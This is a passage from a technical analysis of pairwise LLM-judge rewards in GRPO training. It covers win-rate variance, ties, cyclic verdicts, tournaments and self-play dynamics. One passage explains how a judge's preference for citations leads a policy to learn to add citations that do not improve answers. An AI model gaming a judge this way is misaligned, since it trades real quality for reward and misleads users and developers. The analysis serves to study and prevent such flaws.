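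B(y) = the average of P(y beats y′) over answers y′ from π

This is the Borda score of y against the current policy. If the judge makes each verdict separately and always picks a winner, the outcomes for y are independent, and each is 1 with probability B(y) and 0 otherwise. Their average, the win rate, therefore has

expected value = B(y)

variance = B(y) × (1 − B(y))/(G − 1)

A single comparison gives the same expected reward as a round-robin but G − 1 times the variance, where G is the number of answers in the group. In a group of eight, a round-robin therefore reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

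Since the mean win rate is always 1/2, a rollout with a Borda score above 1/2 gets an advantage with the wrong sign if it loses most of its comparisons. The binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

| Comparisons per rollout | Standard deviation when B = 0.5 | Wrong sign when B = 0.6 | Wrong sign when B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 (group of 8) | 0.19 | 29% | 3% |
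| 15 (group of 16) | 0.13 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 63 (group of 64) | 0.06 | 5% | under 0.01% |

In a group of eight, pairwise comparisons reliably identify a rollout that beats four-fifths of the policy's answers, but they identify a slightly better-than-average rollout only modestly more reliably than a single comparison would.

Some of the variance comes from the judge and some from the draw of opponents:

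B(1 − B) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P

where P is the chance that y beats a particular opponent. Repeating each comparison many times, or using exact probabilities as soft verdicts, removes the first term. Only more opponents can reduce the effect of the second, which reflects whether y happened to meet strong or weak rollouts.

An answer's Borda score is meaningful only relative to the answers it was compared with. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used Borda scores to choose moves in video games and warned against comparing scores from different positions, because each position offers its own set of moves. Likewise, an answer with a win rate of 0.8 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one with 0.6 on another prompt.

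### When the answers are equally good

Suppose all eight rollouts are equally good and the judge picks a winner at random each time. Every Borda score is 1/2, so there is nothing to learn from this group. The win rates still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these chance differences into advantages of the usual size.

Random verdicts average out over many prompts, so they mostly add noise and slow training. A judge that looks undecided but has a consistent bias is more dangerous. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels or similar marks of evidence. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8 per cent of the time, although it could have declared a tie.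 Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 per cent.

Suppose eight rollouts are equally good but four include citations, and the judge prefers a rollout with citations to one without 85.8 per cent of the time. If there are no ties and the judge picks at random between two rollouts of the same kind, the average win rate is about 0.70 with citations and 0.30 without. The advantages average roughly +0.8 and −0.8, so the policy quickly learns to add citations that don't improve the answer.

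Judges become less accurate when answers are close. In Landesberg's test, a pairwise judge compared pairs that pointwise scoring had tied. Its accuracy was 94.1 per cent when the reference labels showed a large gap and 66.3 per cent when the gap was small. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested judges on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. When the ratings were close, a 31-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both orders for about 83 per cent of the pairs, but only 57.1 per cent of those verdicts agreed with the ratings. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts less often and agreed with the ratings 55.0 per cent of the time.

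The ratings of close pairs are probably unreliable too, so even an excellent judge might not have agreed with them much more often. But the result shows that swapping the order of the answers detects only some of the uninformative verdicts, because a judge can consistently favor something unrelated to quality.

Landesberg's pairwise judge rarely declared a tie. But people voting on Chatbot Arena, a website where they compare the answers of two models, declared ties more often when the models were evenly matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1 per cent for the closest pairs of models.

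This undermines the claim by Wang and colleagues that win rates help because they spread out more than pointwise scores. When the answers in a group are equally good, the extra spread is noise. Win rates can also hide this problem. Developers can tell from a tiny standard deviation in pointwise scores that the judge finds little difference between the answers, but a standard deviation of 0.19 in win rates seems to reflect real differences when a strict ranking gives 0.33.

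The test with 10 per cent of verdicts reversed doesn't cover the case where answers are equally good and the verdicts between them are random. It kept four-fifths of each expected gap between win rates, while random verdicts are like reversing 50 per cent, which leaves no expected gap. Using win rates as rewards doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying this noise.

### Ties, soft verdicts and the division by the standard deviation

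The obvious remedies are to allow ties, use soft verdicts, or stop dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the typical size of an advantage (the root mean square) under each remedy for a group of eight equally good rollouts. For comparison, the last row shows a strict ranking of rollouts that differ in quality.

| Verdicts | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| One random verdict per pair | 1 | 0.19 |
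| Two random verdicts per pair, a tie if they disagree | 1 | 0.13 |
| Soft verdicts of about 0.5, with random errors of 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Strict ranking of different rollouts | 1 | 0.33 |

Ties and soft verdicts bring the win rates closer together, but standard GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which spreads them out again. Ties and soft verdicts therefore remove the noise only if all the win rates are exactly equal. This happens, for example, when position alone decides the verdicts and the judge sees both orders, but almost never when the verdicts are random.

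Removing the division helps only partly if the judge must always pick a winner. The noise in the first row is still 58 per cent as large as the advantages from a real ranking. In general, the ratio is √(3/(G + 1)), so it falls to 42 per cent in a group of 16. Combining soft verdicts with no division reduces the noise to about 6 per cent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues combined ties with no division when they trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas. Their policy judges its own answers, in groups of eight, and sees every pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the program records a tie. It then fits strengths with the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties:

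P(i beats j) = exp(s_i)/(exp(s_i) + ν × exp(s_j)), with ν > 1

The remaining probability is split between j winning and a tie. For example, if two answers are equally strong and ν is 2, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one-third. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other seven, without division by the standard deviation. This equals 8/7 times the difference between the rollout's reward and the group mean.

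A group full of ties would therefore produce almost no update, except that the reward also includes a length penalty. The program subtracts the group's average length from each answer's length, divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, and multiplies by 0.30. If all the answers are equally strong, this penalty alone produces advantages with a typical size of 0.34. Tiny differences in length count as much as large ones, so the reward again magnifies small differences. The paper's training runs all used the full combination of remedies, so its results can't show how much each one helped.

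Ties can also discard real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The instructions stopped judges from choosing worse answers for their citations, but also made them declare ties when one answer was moderately better. In the main test of such gaps, two human annotators had agreed on the better answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. A two-step procedure worked better, with one call rewriting both answers in a neutral format without citations and a second call comparing them. It required an extra call, but the judges then chose the better answer in at least 96.5 per cent of cases.

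A rollout's win rate also depends on how the program counts ties. Suppose a rollout wins one comparison and ties the other six. If a tie counts as half a win, the rollout's win rate is 0.57. If the program leaves ties out, the rollout's win rate is 1, the same as if it had beaten all seven opponents. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* likewise found that leaving out ties makes small differences between models look larger.

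Soft verdicts avoid a fixed cut-off between a win and a tie, but they are only as accurate as the judge's probabilities. Landesberg compared two ways of getting these from GPT-5. The average calibration error was 0.12 when the judge stated the probability that one answer was better, and 0.27 when the program calculated it from the probabilities of the judge's output tokens. These errors matter most if they always favour the same style, because averaging over opponents then doesn't remove them.

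If the judge scores both answers, the developer can also choose to count a win only when the gap between the scores exceeds a set margin. *Think Before You Score* uses a similar rule to train its pointwise judge. Its first version used soft win rates as the judge's reward, but a wider gap always increased the reward, even when the judge had already ordered the two images correctly, and the scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. With the new rule, the reward stops growing once the gap reaches the margin. In policy training, a margin would turn the closest verdicts into ties, but the developer would have to set it high enough to exclude noise without also excluding small improvements.

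## What happens to the advantages when the verdicts form a cycle?

A judge can decide that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which makes the three answers a cyclic triad. A cycle can arise by chance when the judge picks more or less at random between answers of similar quality, or when the judge weighs different features in different pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of preferring whichever option is better on two of three features.

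### How often do judges produce cycles?

Comparing three answers in pairs gives three verdicts, which have eight possible combinations, and two of these are cycles. If each verdict were a coin toss, 25 per cent of triples would be cyclic.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave judges three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the answer with the higher average probability won. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5 per cent when they were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21 to 23 per cent whichever models it compared, little better than choosing at random. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96 per cent of instructions.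 But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order never changed its preference, so position bias can't be the only cause.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, three times per pair. Eight is also a common group size in GRPO. When the judges assessed coherence, the average share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1 per cent for Mistral-Small-3.1. The cycles were unevenly spread across documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one, and in the worst case 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic.

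Other studies count cycles differently. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of groups of four that contain any cycle, which was 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Such a group has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so the share of triples that are cyclic is between a quarter and a half of those figures. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long-form answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama-4 and 15.3 for Gemini-2.5. It counts a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain that the third could contradict. A cyclic triple always meets this condition, but a consistent one does so only a third of the time. If the percentages refer to testable triples, the rates for all triples are much lower.

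*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used JEV, a judge that attaches a probability to each verdict, to compare every pair among 80 responses. The verdicts formed cycles in 639 of the 82,160 triples. The table shows these results on one scale.

| Judge | Source | Share of triples that are cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | – | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
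| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | about 5.7% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | about 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | about 1.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Gupta and Kumar | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 2.1–4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 1.3–2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gupta and Kumar | 0.8% |
| JEV | *JEV versus LLMs* | 0.8% |

Apart from GPT-3.5-Turbo, these judges are far more consistent than random verdicts would be. In most of the studies, though, different systems or people wrote the answers. Rollouts in a training group are more similar to each other, so they probably produce more cycles.

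The frequency of cycles also depends on how the program handles position bias. Brocai and Becker showed six judges every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict changed. Pure cycles then made up 0.0 per cent of triples for every judge, on both school reading texts and student essays. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were milder, with A tying with B and B tying with C, but A beating C. This milder kind affected between 4 and 29 per cent of triples.

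*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as a violation when A beats C but B ties with both, which is one reason its rates look so high. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7 per cent of sets of four answers and 24.3 per cent of sets of five contained a violation. This pattern of ties does no harm to a win-rate reward. A gets 0.75, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.25, which is sensible if the judge can tell A from C but can't tell either from B.

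### How cycles squeeze the win rates

In any three rollouts, either one beats both of the others or the three form a cycle. A rollout with s_i wins beats s_i(s_i − 1)/2 different pairs of opponents. Subtracting all of these from the number of triples leaves the number of cyclic triads:

c = G(G − 1)(G − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940 to measure how reliable a judge is. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that rank people for housing or emergency care. The count needs only the win totals, so a training program can compute it without searching for cycles.

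The formula also fixes the sum of the squared win totals, and with it the variance of the win rates. If the judge always picks a winner,

variance = (G + 1)/(12(G − 1)) − 2c/(G(G − 1)²)

The first term is the variance for a strict ranking. Each cyclic triad reduces the variance by the same amount, wherever it lies in the group.

In the simplest case, three rollouts form a cycle and each wins once, so all win rates are 1/2. The formula gives 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. All advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the comparisons.

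In a group of four rollouts, one can beat the other three while those three form a cycle. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, uses groups of this size, with six judge calls per group and the sum of a rollout's results as its reward. Suppose A beats the other three, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The win totals are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. In a strict ranking, A would get only +1.34 for the same three wins. A's advantage is larger with the cycle because the other three have equal totals. These advantages are the same as if the judge had called B, C and D equally good, which is reasonable if the cycle came from close decisions.

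A group of eight rollouts can have at most 20 cyclic triads. At that maximum, four rollouts have four wins each and the other four have three. The win rates have a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 0.33 in a strict ranking. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A one-win difference between rollouts therefore becomes a difference of 2 in advantage, compared with 0.44 in a strict ranking. If a rollout with four wins has beaten one with three, reversing that verdict swaps their advantages.

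For a group of eight, cycles multiply the value of a win by 1/√(1 − c/21). The table shows how this grows.

| Cyclic triads out of 56 | Comparable case | Standard deviation of win rates | Advantage from one extra win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strict ranking | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Roughly the average for Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 14 | Average for coin tosses | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 17 | Worst document in Gupta and Kumar | 0.14 | 1.00 |
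| 20 | Maximum | 0.07 | 2.00 |

Most judges produce cycles at rates that barely affect the average group. The harm is concentrated in the few groups with many cycles, where the judge's verdicts contain the least information about which answers are better and each verdict has the most influence on the update.

Larger groups don't make this much worse. They contain more triples, so they are more likely to include a cycle somewhere. But the rollouts are independent samples from the same policy, so the expected share of triples that are cyclic, r, doesn't depend on the group size. Relative to a strict ranking, the expected variance of the win rates is

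1 − 4r(G − 2)/(G + 1)

With r at 4.1 per cent, this is 89 per cent for a group of eight and 84 per cent for a group of 64.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that r stayed about constant as they added items. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, in which r falls quickly. However, they varied the number of items by taking random subsets of the same set, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set. In their Bradley–Terry model, each added item widens the range of strengths. The constant r is therefore not evidence that the judges depart from a Bradley–Terry model.

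One recommended measure is the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triads to the maximum possible number. For an odd number of rollouts, this equals the variance of the win rates divided by the variance they would have under a strict ranking. A developer whose judge never declares ties can therefore monitor cycles by logging the standard deviation of the win rates before GRPO divides by it.

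A judge with a high coefficient can still be consistently biased and give wrong verdicts, and its ranking may change on a second run. Of the three small models Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama-3-8B was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

### The part of the verdicts that never reaches the advantages

Win rates can also be derived by asking which scores fit the verdicts best. Write y_ij = o_ij − 1/2, which is +1/2 for a win, −1/2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If each rollout had a score μ_i and the verdicts reflected the differences, y_ij would equal μ_i − μ_j. Real verdicts don't fit exactly, so choose the scores that minimise

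Σ_{i<j} (y_ij − (μ_i − μ_j))², with the scores adding up to zero

Setting the derivative for μ_i to zero gives Σ_j y_ij = Gμ_i. The left-hand side is (G − 1)(w_i − 1/2), so

μ_i = ((G − 1)/G) × (w_i − 1/2)

The best-fitting scores are the win rates, shifted and rescaled. GRPO removes both changes, so the two produce identical advantages.

This is the simplest case of HodgeRank, a method from 2011 that splits pairwise results into a part that follows from scores and a part that doesn't. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) calls these the linear and cyclic parts and uses the size of the cyclic part to test whether a ranking is a fair summary. The two parts are orthogonal. In a full round-robin, the cyclic part sums to zero for every rollout, so it can't affect the win rates.

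In the group of four with A above a cycle, the scores are 0.375 for A and −0.125 for each of the others. These scores exactly account for A's three wins, and the leftover consists of the verdicts among B, C and D. If the judge had reversed those three of the six verdicts, so that C beat B, D beat C and B beat D, every advantage would be the same.

Pokharel and colleagues write that the leftover is negligible when a group has almost no cyclic triads, but this isn't true of win-or-lose verdicts, which produce a leftover even without cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the scores put A twice as far ahead of C as of B, but the judge records a plain win in both cases. Because of this mismatch, in a group of eight rollouts, the scores account for only 75 per cent of the sum of squared verdicts when the ranking is strict. They account for 25 per cent on average when the verdicts are coin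 tosses, and for less than 4 per cent when there are 20 cyclic triads. GRPO scales the scores to the same overall size in all three cases.

Ignoring the cyclic part makes sense if it is noise. But if the judge does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a single number per rollout can't represent those preferences. Win rates then treat the three as equal within this group, although a policy trained on such verdicts for many steps may move from one answer to the next.

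### A knockout lets the draw decide

A knockout doesn't treat the members of a cycle as equals. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. In a bracket of four, one of the first three meets D in the first round and wins. The other two meet each other, and the winner of that match turns out to be the one that loses to the rollout that met D:

| D's first opponent | Winner of the other match | Final |
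|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

Whoever draws D wins the tournament, so with a random draw each of the three is champion a third of the time.

If a knockout awards one point per match won and pairs A with D in the first round, A scores 2, B scores 1, and C and D score 0. The advantages are +1.51 for A, +0.30 for B and −0.90 for both C and D. C gets the same penalty as D, which loses to every other rollout, even though C would have beaten A. In a round-robin, A, B and C would each win two comparisons and get +0.58, while D would get −1.73.

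Seeding the bracket is almost as fragile as using a random draw. If D is the lowest seed, whichever of A, B and C has the highest seeding score meets D in the first round and becomes champion. The result then depends on the seeding order, which rests on one comparison of each response with the anchor.

Averaging over draws solves the problem in this example. Over the three possible draws, A, B and C each earn three points and D earns none, which gives the same advantages as a round-robin. This supports Yang and colleagues' use of repeated tournaments. But three random draws give A, B and C one match each against D only 22 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of the time the same rollout meets D in all three.

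A knockout also hides the cycle. Its G − 1 matches connect all the rollouts without closing a loop, so whatever the results, some set of scores fits them perfectly. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect a cycle when the comparisons form a tree like this. Comparing every rollout with one anchor has the same limitation. The developer sees a consistent ranking and can't tell from the results that a different draw or anchor would have changed it.

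Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single anchor, using each model in turn as the anchor. Only 20 per cent of the models held the same rank in all 20 lists. Most of the changes in rank came from uneven margins, since no three models formed a cycle once the results were averaged over all instructions. A training group has only one prompt, so its verdicts don't benefit from that averaging.

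### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with the same verdicts

Fitting strengths to the knockout results doesn't recover the verdicts from matches that weren't played. The table shows the regularised fit from *Reasoning Arena* applied to the three matches played when A is drawn against D. The round-robin column uses all six verdicts.

| Rollout | Round-robin advantage | Knockout points | Advantage from points | Strength fitted to the bracket | Advantage from strength |
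|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | 2 | +1.51 | 0.98 | +1.57 |
| B | +0.58 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| C | +0.58 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.65 | −1.05 |
| D | −1.73 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.40 | −0.65 |

The fit ranks C last, below D, because C lost to B while D lost to A, which looks stronger because it beat B. This inference is sound if the judge's preferences follow a single scale, but here C would have beaten both A and D.

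With all six verdicts, the fit gives A, B and C equal strengths of 0.37 and D a strength of −1.11. The advantages are the same as those from win rates. The fitted model gives A, B and C a 50% chance of beating each other, although the judge chose a clear winner each time, so it treats the cycle as noise in the verdicts.

Gupta and Kumar found that win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths agreed equally well with human rankings for all four judges, which was guaranteed because the two always give the same order in a full round-robin. Methods designed to repair cycles did not consistently do better. However, every agreement score in that test is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that they compared a single ranking of the eight systems for each judge. If so, the differences between methods amount to one pair of systems out of 28. Such a ranking also pools results from 30 documents, so it gives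 little idea of how well a repair works on the verdicts for one prompt.

### Which remedies work?

Showing each pair in both orders is a good first step if the judge is capable. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer non-transitive cases this way than when the answers appeared in random order. GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended mostly on position, produced slightly more. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt helped a little, but asking the judge to reason step by step made cycles more common, even though it reduced position bias. Both judges are now old, so these effects may not carry over to current ones.

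Wang, Song and colleagues go further than swapping. They add up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and choose the most likely outcome. With GPT-4o, this cut the share of inconsistent sets from 11.7 to 2.8 per cent for sets of four, and from 24.3 to 6.0 per cent for sets of five. Part of that reduction probably comes from fewer ties, which matters little for win rates. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, from 78.7 to 81.5 per cent.

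Repeating the comparisons helps only when the cycles come from noise around a real ranking. The table shows how often three answers form a cycle under three assumptions about the judge, with each pair decided either by one verdict or by a majority of five.

| Judge's probabilities | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B 70%, B beats C 70%, A beats C 85% | 15% | 4% |
| All pairs 50% | 25% | 25% |
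| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% | 28% | 35% |

In the first case, extra votes reveal the ranking. In the second, there is no ranking to find. In the third, the judge's preferences are themselves cyclic, so extra votes make the cycle appear more consistently.

Researchers still disagree about which case is typical. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random errors by the judge. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around one ranking can explain inconsistent verdicts. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including which of two jokes is funnier and which of two cities is larger. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

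If each item has one score and the noise is independent, the verdicts must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For nearly every combination of model and task, the verdicts broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several rankings, in which the model follows one at random, often predicted new verdicts better than a single ranking did. In 8 of the 28 combinations, however, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking.

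This is good evidence that the verdicts often don't fit on one scale, but weaker evidence that real cycles are common. A judge can break the rule without creating a cycle, as in the earlier example of three travel plans, where A beats both of the others. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the first answer was at least as likely as not to beat the third in 98.4 per cent of triples, as a ranking requires, but only 80.2 per cent of triples met the stronger condition.

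Swapping the order changed JEV's choice in 37 per cent of the pairs where it gave that choice a probability below 0.5 (which could happen because a tie was a third option), and in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. If a judge's probabilities are this informative, a program can repeat only the uncertain pairs.

### Removing verdicts or whole groups

Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove the verdicts that create cycles before calculating the reward. They first order the rollouts by moving any with no remaining losses to the front and any with no remaining wins to the back. When neither exists, they take the rollout with the best balance of wins and losses. They then delete every verdict that contradicts the order. A rollout's reward is its wins minus its losses in the verdicts that are left.

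This works well when one verdict contradicts many others. Suppose the verdicts rank five rollouts from A (best) to E (worst), except that E beats B. The win totals are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so B ties with C, and D ties with E. Deleting E's win over B breaks every cycle, and the rewards (wins minus losses) become 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3. This order is correct if the deleted verdict was wrong.

With a pure cycle, the method produces an arbitrary ranking. A, B and C each have one win and one loss, so they are tied. If the program starts with A, it keeps A's win over B and B's win over C and deletes C's win over A. The rewards for A, B and C are then 1, 0 and −1, and their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If it started with B, B would get +1.22 instead. Win rates would give all three an advantage of zero, which is a better response to a tie.

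On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, policies trained with the method beat the best of four alternatives by 0.9 points at 14 billion parameters and by 0.6 at 8 billion. The reported margins of error are about one point. In any group without a cycle, the method deletes nothing and gives the same advantages as win rates, so a large gain over win rates would be surprising.

At the rates Gupta and Kumar measured, discarding every group with a cycle would waste between a third and a half of groups of eight, even though a single cyclic triad raises the value of a win by only 2.5 per cent. A more sensible filter would drop groups whose win rates are no more spread out than if each verdict were a coin toss, which for eight rollouts means a standard deviation of about 0.19 or less.

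Not dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect and needs no cut-off. The update then shrinks as cycles accumulate, without extra judge calls or a decision about which verdict was wrong.

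## Where does repeated training on win rates take the policy?

A rollout's win rate is measured against the policy's own answers, so each update changes the opponents that the next rollouts will face. An answer that earns a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, even if the judge stays the same.

### The average push on an answer

Take a single prompt, and leave out clipping, the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the division by the standard deviation. The mean win rate in a group is always 1/2, so rollout i has an advantage of w_i − 1/2. The update moves the parameters by this amount in the direction ∇ log π(y_i), which makes the rollout more likely. The expected win rate of an answer y is its Borda score B(y) against the current policy. Averaged over all possible groups, the update per rollout is therefore

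expected update = Σ_y π(y) × (B(y) − 1/2) × ∇ log π(y)

Training makes an answer more likely if it beats the policy's current answers more than half the time. The group size doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects only the noise.

The same expression is the gradient of the probability that the policy beats a frozen copy of itself. If the copy changed along with the policy, the gradient would be zero, because any policy beats itself exactly half the time. The update therefore improves the policy against its current version, but there may be no fixed measure of quality that rises with every step. Swamy and colleagues describe the win rate as a reward model that depends on the current policy.

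The long-run behaviour is easiest to follow if each answer's probability can change separately. The natural update is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × B_t(y))

where η is the step size. Game theorists know this rule as Hedge, or multiplicative weights. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapt it to language models. In each round they fine-tune the policy so that the log-probability of an answer changes by about η times its win rate minus 1/2.

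GRPO only approximates this rule. A plain gradient step moves rare answers more slowly, because the expected update weights each answer by its probability π(y). A neural network also can't change the probability of one answer without changing others. The examples below use Hedge with η = 1.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

In a large group, the win rates are close to the Borda scores, so their standard deviation is nearly the same in every group for a given prompt. Dividing by this standard deviation changes the length of the step for that prompt but not its direction. Prompts whose answers have similar Borda scores get relatively larger steps.

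This matters most when the policy has reached a balance where every answer has a Borda score of 1/2. The expected update is then zero, but the division magnifies the noise, as it does in a group of equally good answers, so the policy keeps moving at random.

In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can also change the direction of the update. Suppose half of the policy's output consists of near-identical copies that tie with each other, and the other half consists of distinct answers that the judge ranks above the copies. A rare answer that beats the copies but loses to the distinct answers has a Borda score of 1/2, so its average advantage should be zero. In groups of four, its average advantage after division is +0.06, because its wins tend to come in groups with many ties, where the win rates are less spread out and the division magnifies their differences more. In groups of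 two or three without ties, this distortion disappears because every group that produces an update has the same standard deviation.

### The three travel plans over many updates

In the earlier example, A beats B with probability 0.60 and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.95. If c is C's share of the policy's answers, the Borda scores of A and B differ by

B(A) − B(B) = 0.1 − 0.5c

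B therefore gains on A while C's share is above 1/5, and A gains on B once C's share is below 1/5. C's share keeps falling because C loses to both. The table shows a policy that starts with equal shares.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

B leads for the first seven updates because it beats C so often. Once C is rare, beating it adds little to B's win rate, and A takes the lead. The one-step reversal therefore corrects itself if training continues long enough. If training stops after five updates, the most likely answer is still B, which loses to A 60 per cent of the time.

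### A fixed opponent gives a fixed reward

If the opponents come from a fixed distribution, each answer's expected reward is fixed too, and training maximises the win rate against those opponents. When A, B and C each make up a third of the opponents, their expected rewards are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.33. The policy moves towards B and stays there, because C remains among the opponents throughout training and beating it continues to earn reward. This can happen in any method with fixed anchors if the anchors include enough answers like C.

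*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Maximising the win rate against a fixed distribution is an optimisation problem, but it becomes a game if the opponent improves too. The best policy generally depends on which fixed opponent is used. If the judge's probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model, however, the same policy is best against every opponent, and the choice of opponent affects only the speed and noise of training.

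In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation policies both by self-play and against the fixed initial policy. With a large language model as judge, the self-play policy beat the fixed-opponent policy 79 per cent of the time. It also did better against the initial policy, winning 98 per cent of comparisons, compared with 94 per cent for the fixed-opponent policy. Training against the initial policy should have produced the best result against it, so the fixed-opponent run can't have reached its optimum. One possible reason is that nearly every summary soon beat the initial policy, leaving few differences to learn from.

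The comparison is therefore better evidence of how easy the two objectives are to optimise than of which has the better solution. Similarly, Zhang and Ranganath found in their own experiments that optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### Why the policy circles in rock-paper-scissors

In the travel example, A beats both of the others, so the policy has somewhere to settle. A cyclic judge offers no such answer. Suppose the policy answers rock, paper and scissors with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that identical answers tie. The Borda scores are

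rock: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45

paper: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.65

scissors: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.40

Paper becomes more common because it beats rock, which is very common. Once paper is more common than rock, scissors has a Borda score above 1/2 and starts to grow. Its growth then raises rock's score above 1/2 again. The table shows the policy at the start and at each later peak.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate against the policy in the row above |
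|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 55% |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 58% |
| 23 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 63% |

Each of these policies beats the one before it, yet the last beats the first only 47 per cent of the time. A developer who tests each checkpoint only against its predecessor would see what looks like steady progress. Testing each checkpoint against several older ones would reveal the loop.

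With infinitely small steps, the policy would follow a closed loop. Each log-probability changes at a rate of B(y) − 1/2, and the three Borda scores always add up to 3/2, so the rates sum to zero and the product of the shares stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Equal shares would have a product of about 0.037, so the policy would never reach them. Each share would swing between about 0.18 and 0.52.

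Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a general version of this for two-player zero-sum games. If some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Several standard learning rules behave this way, so replacing Hedge with another of them doesn't prevent this.

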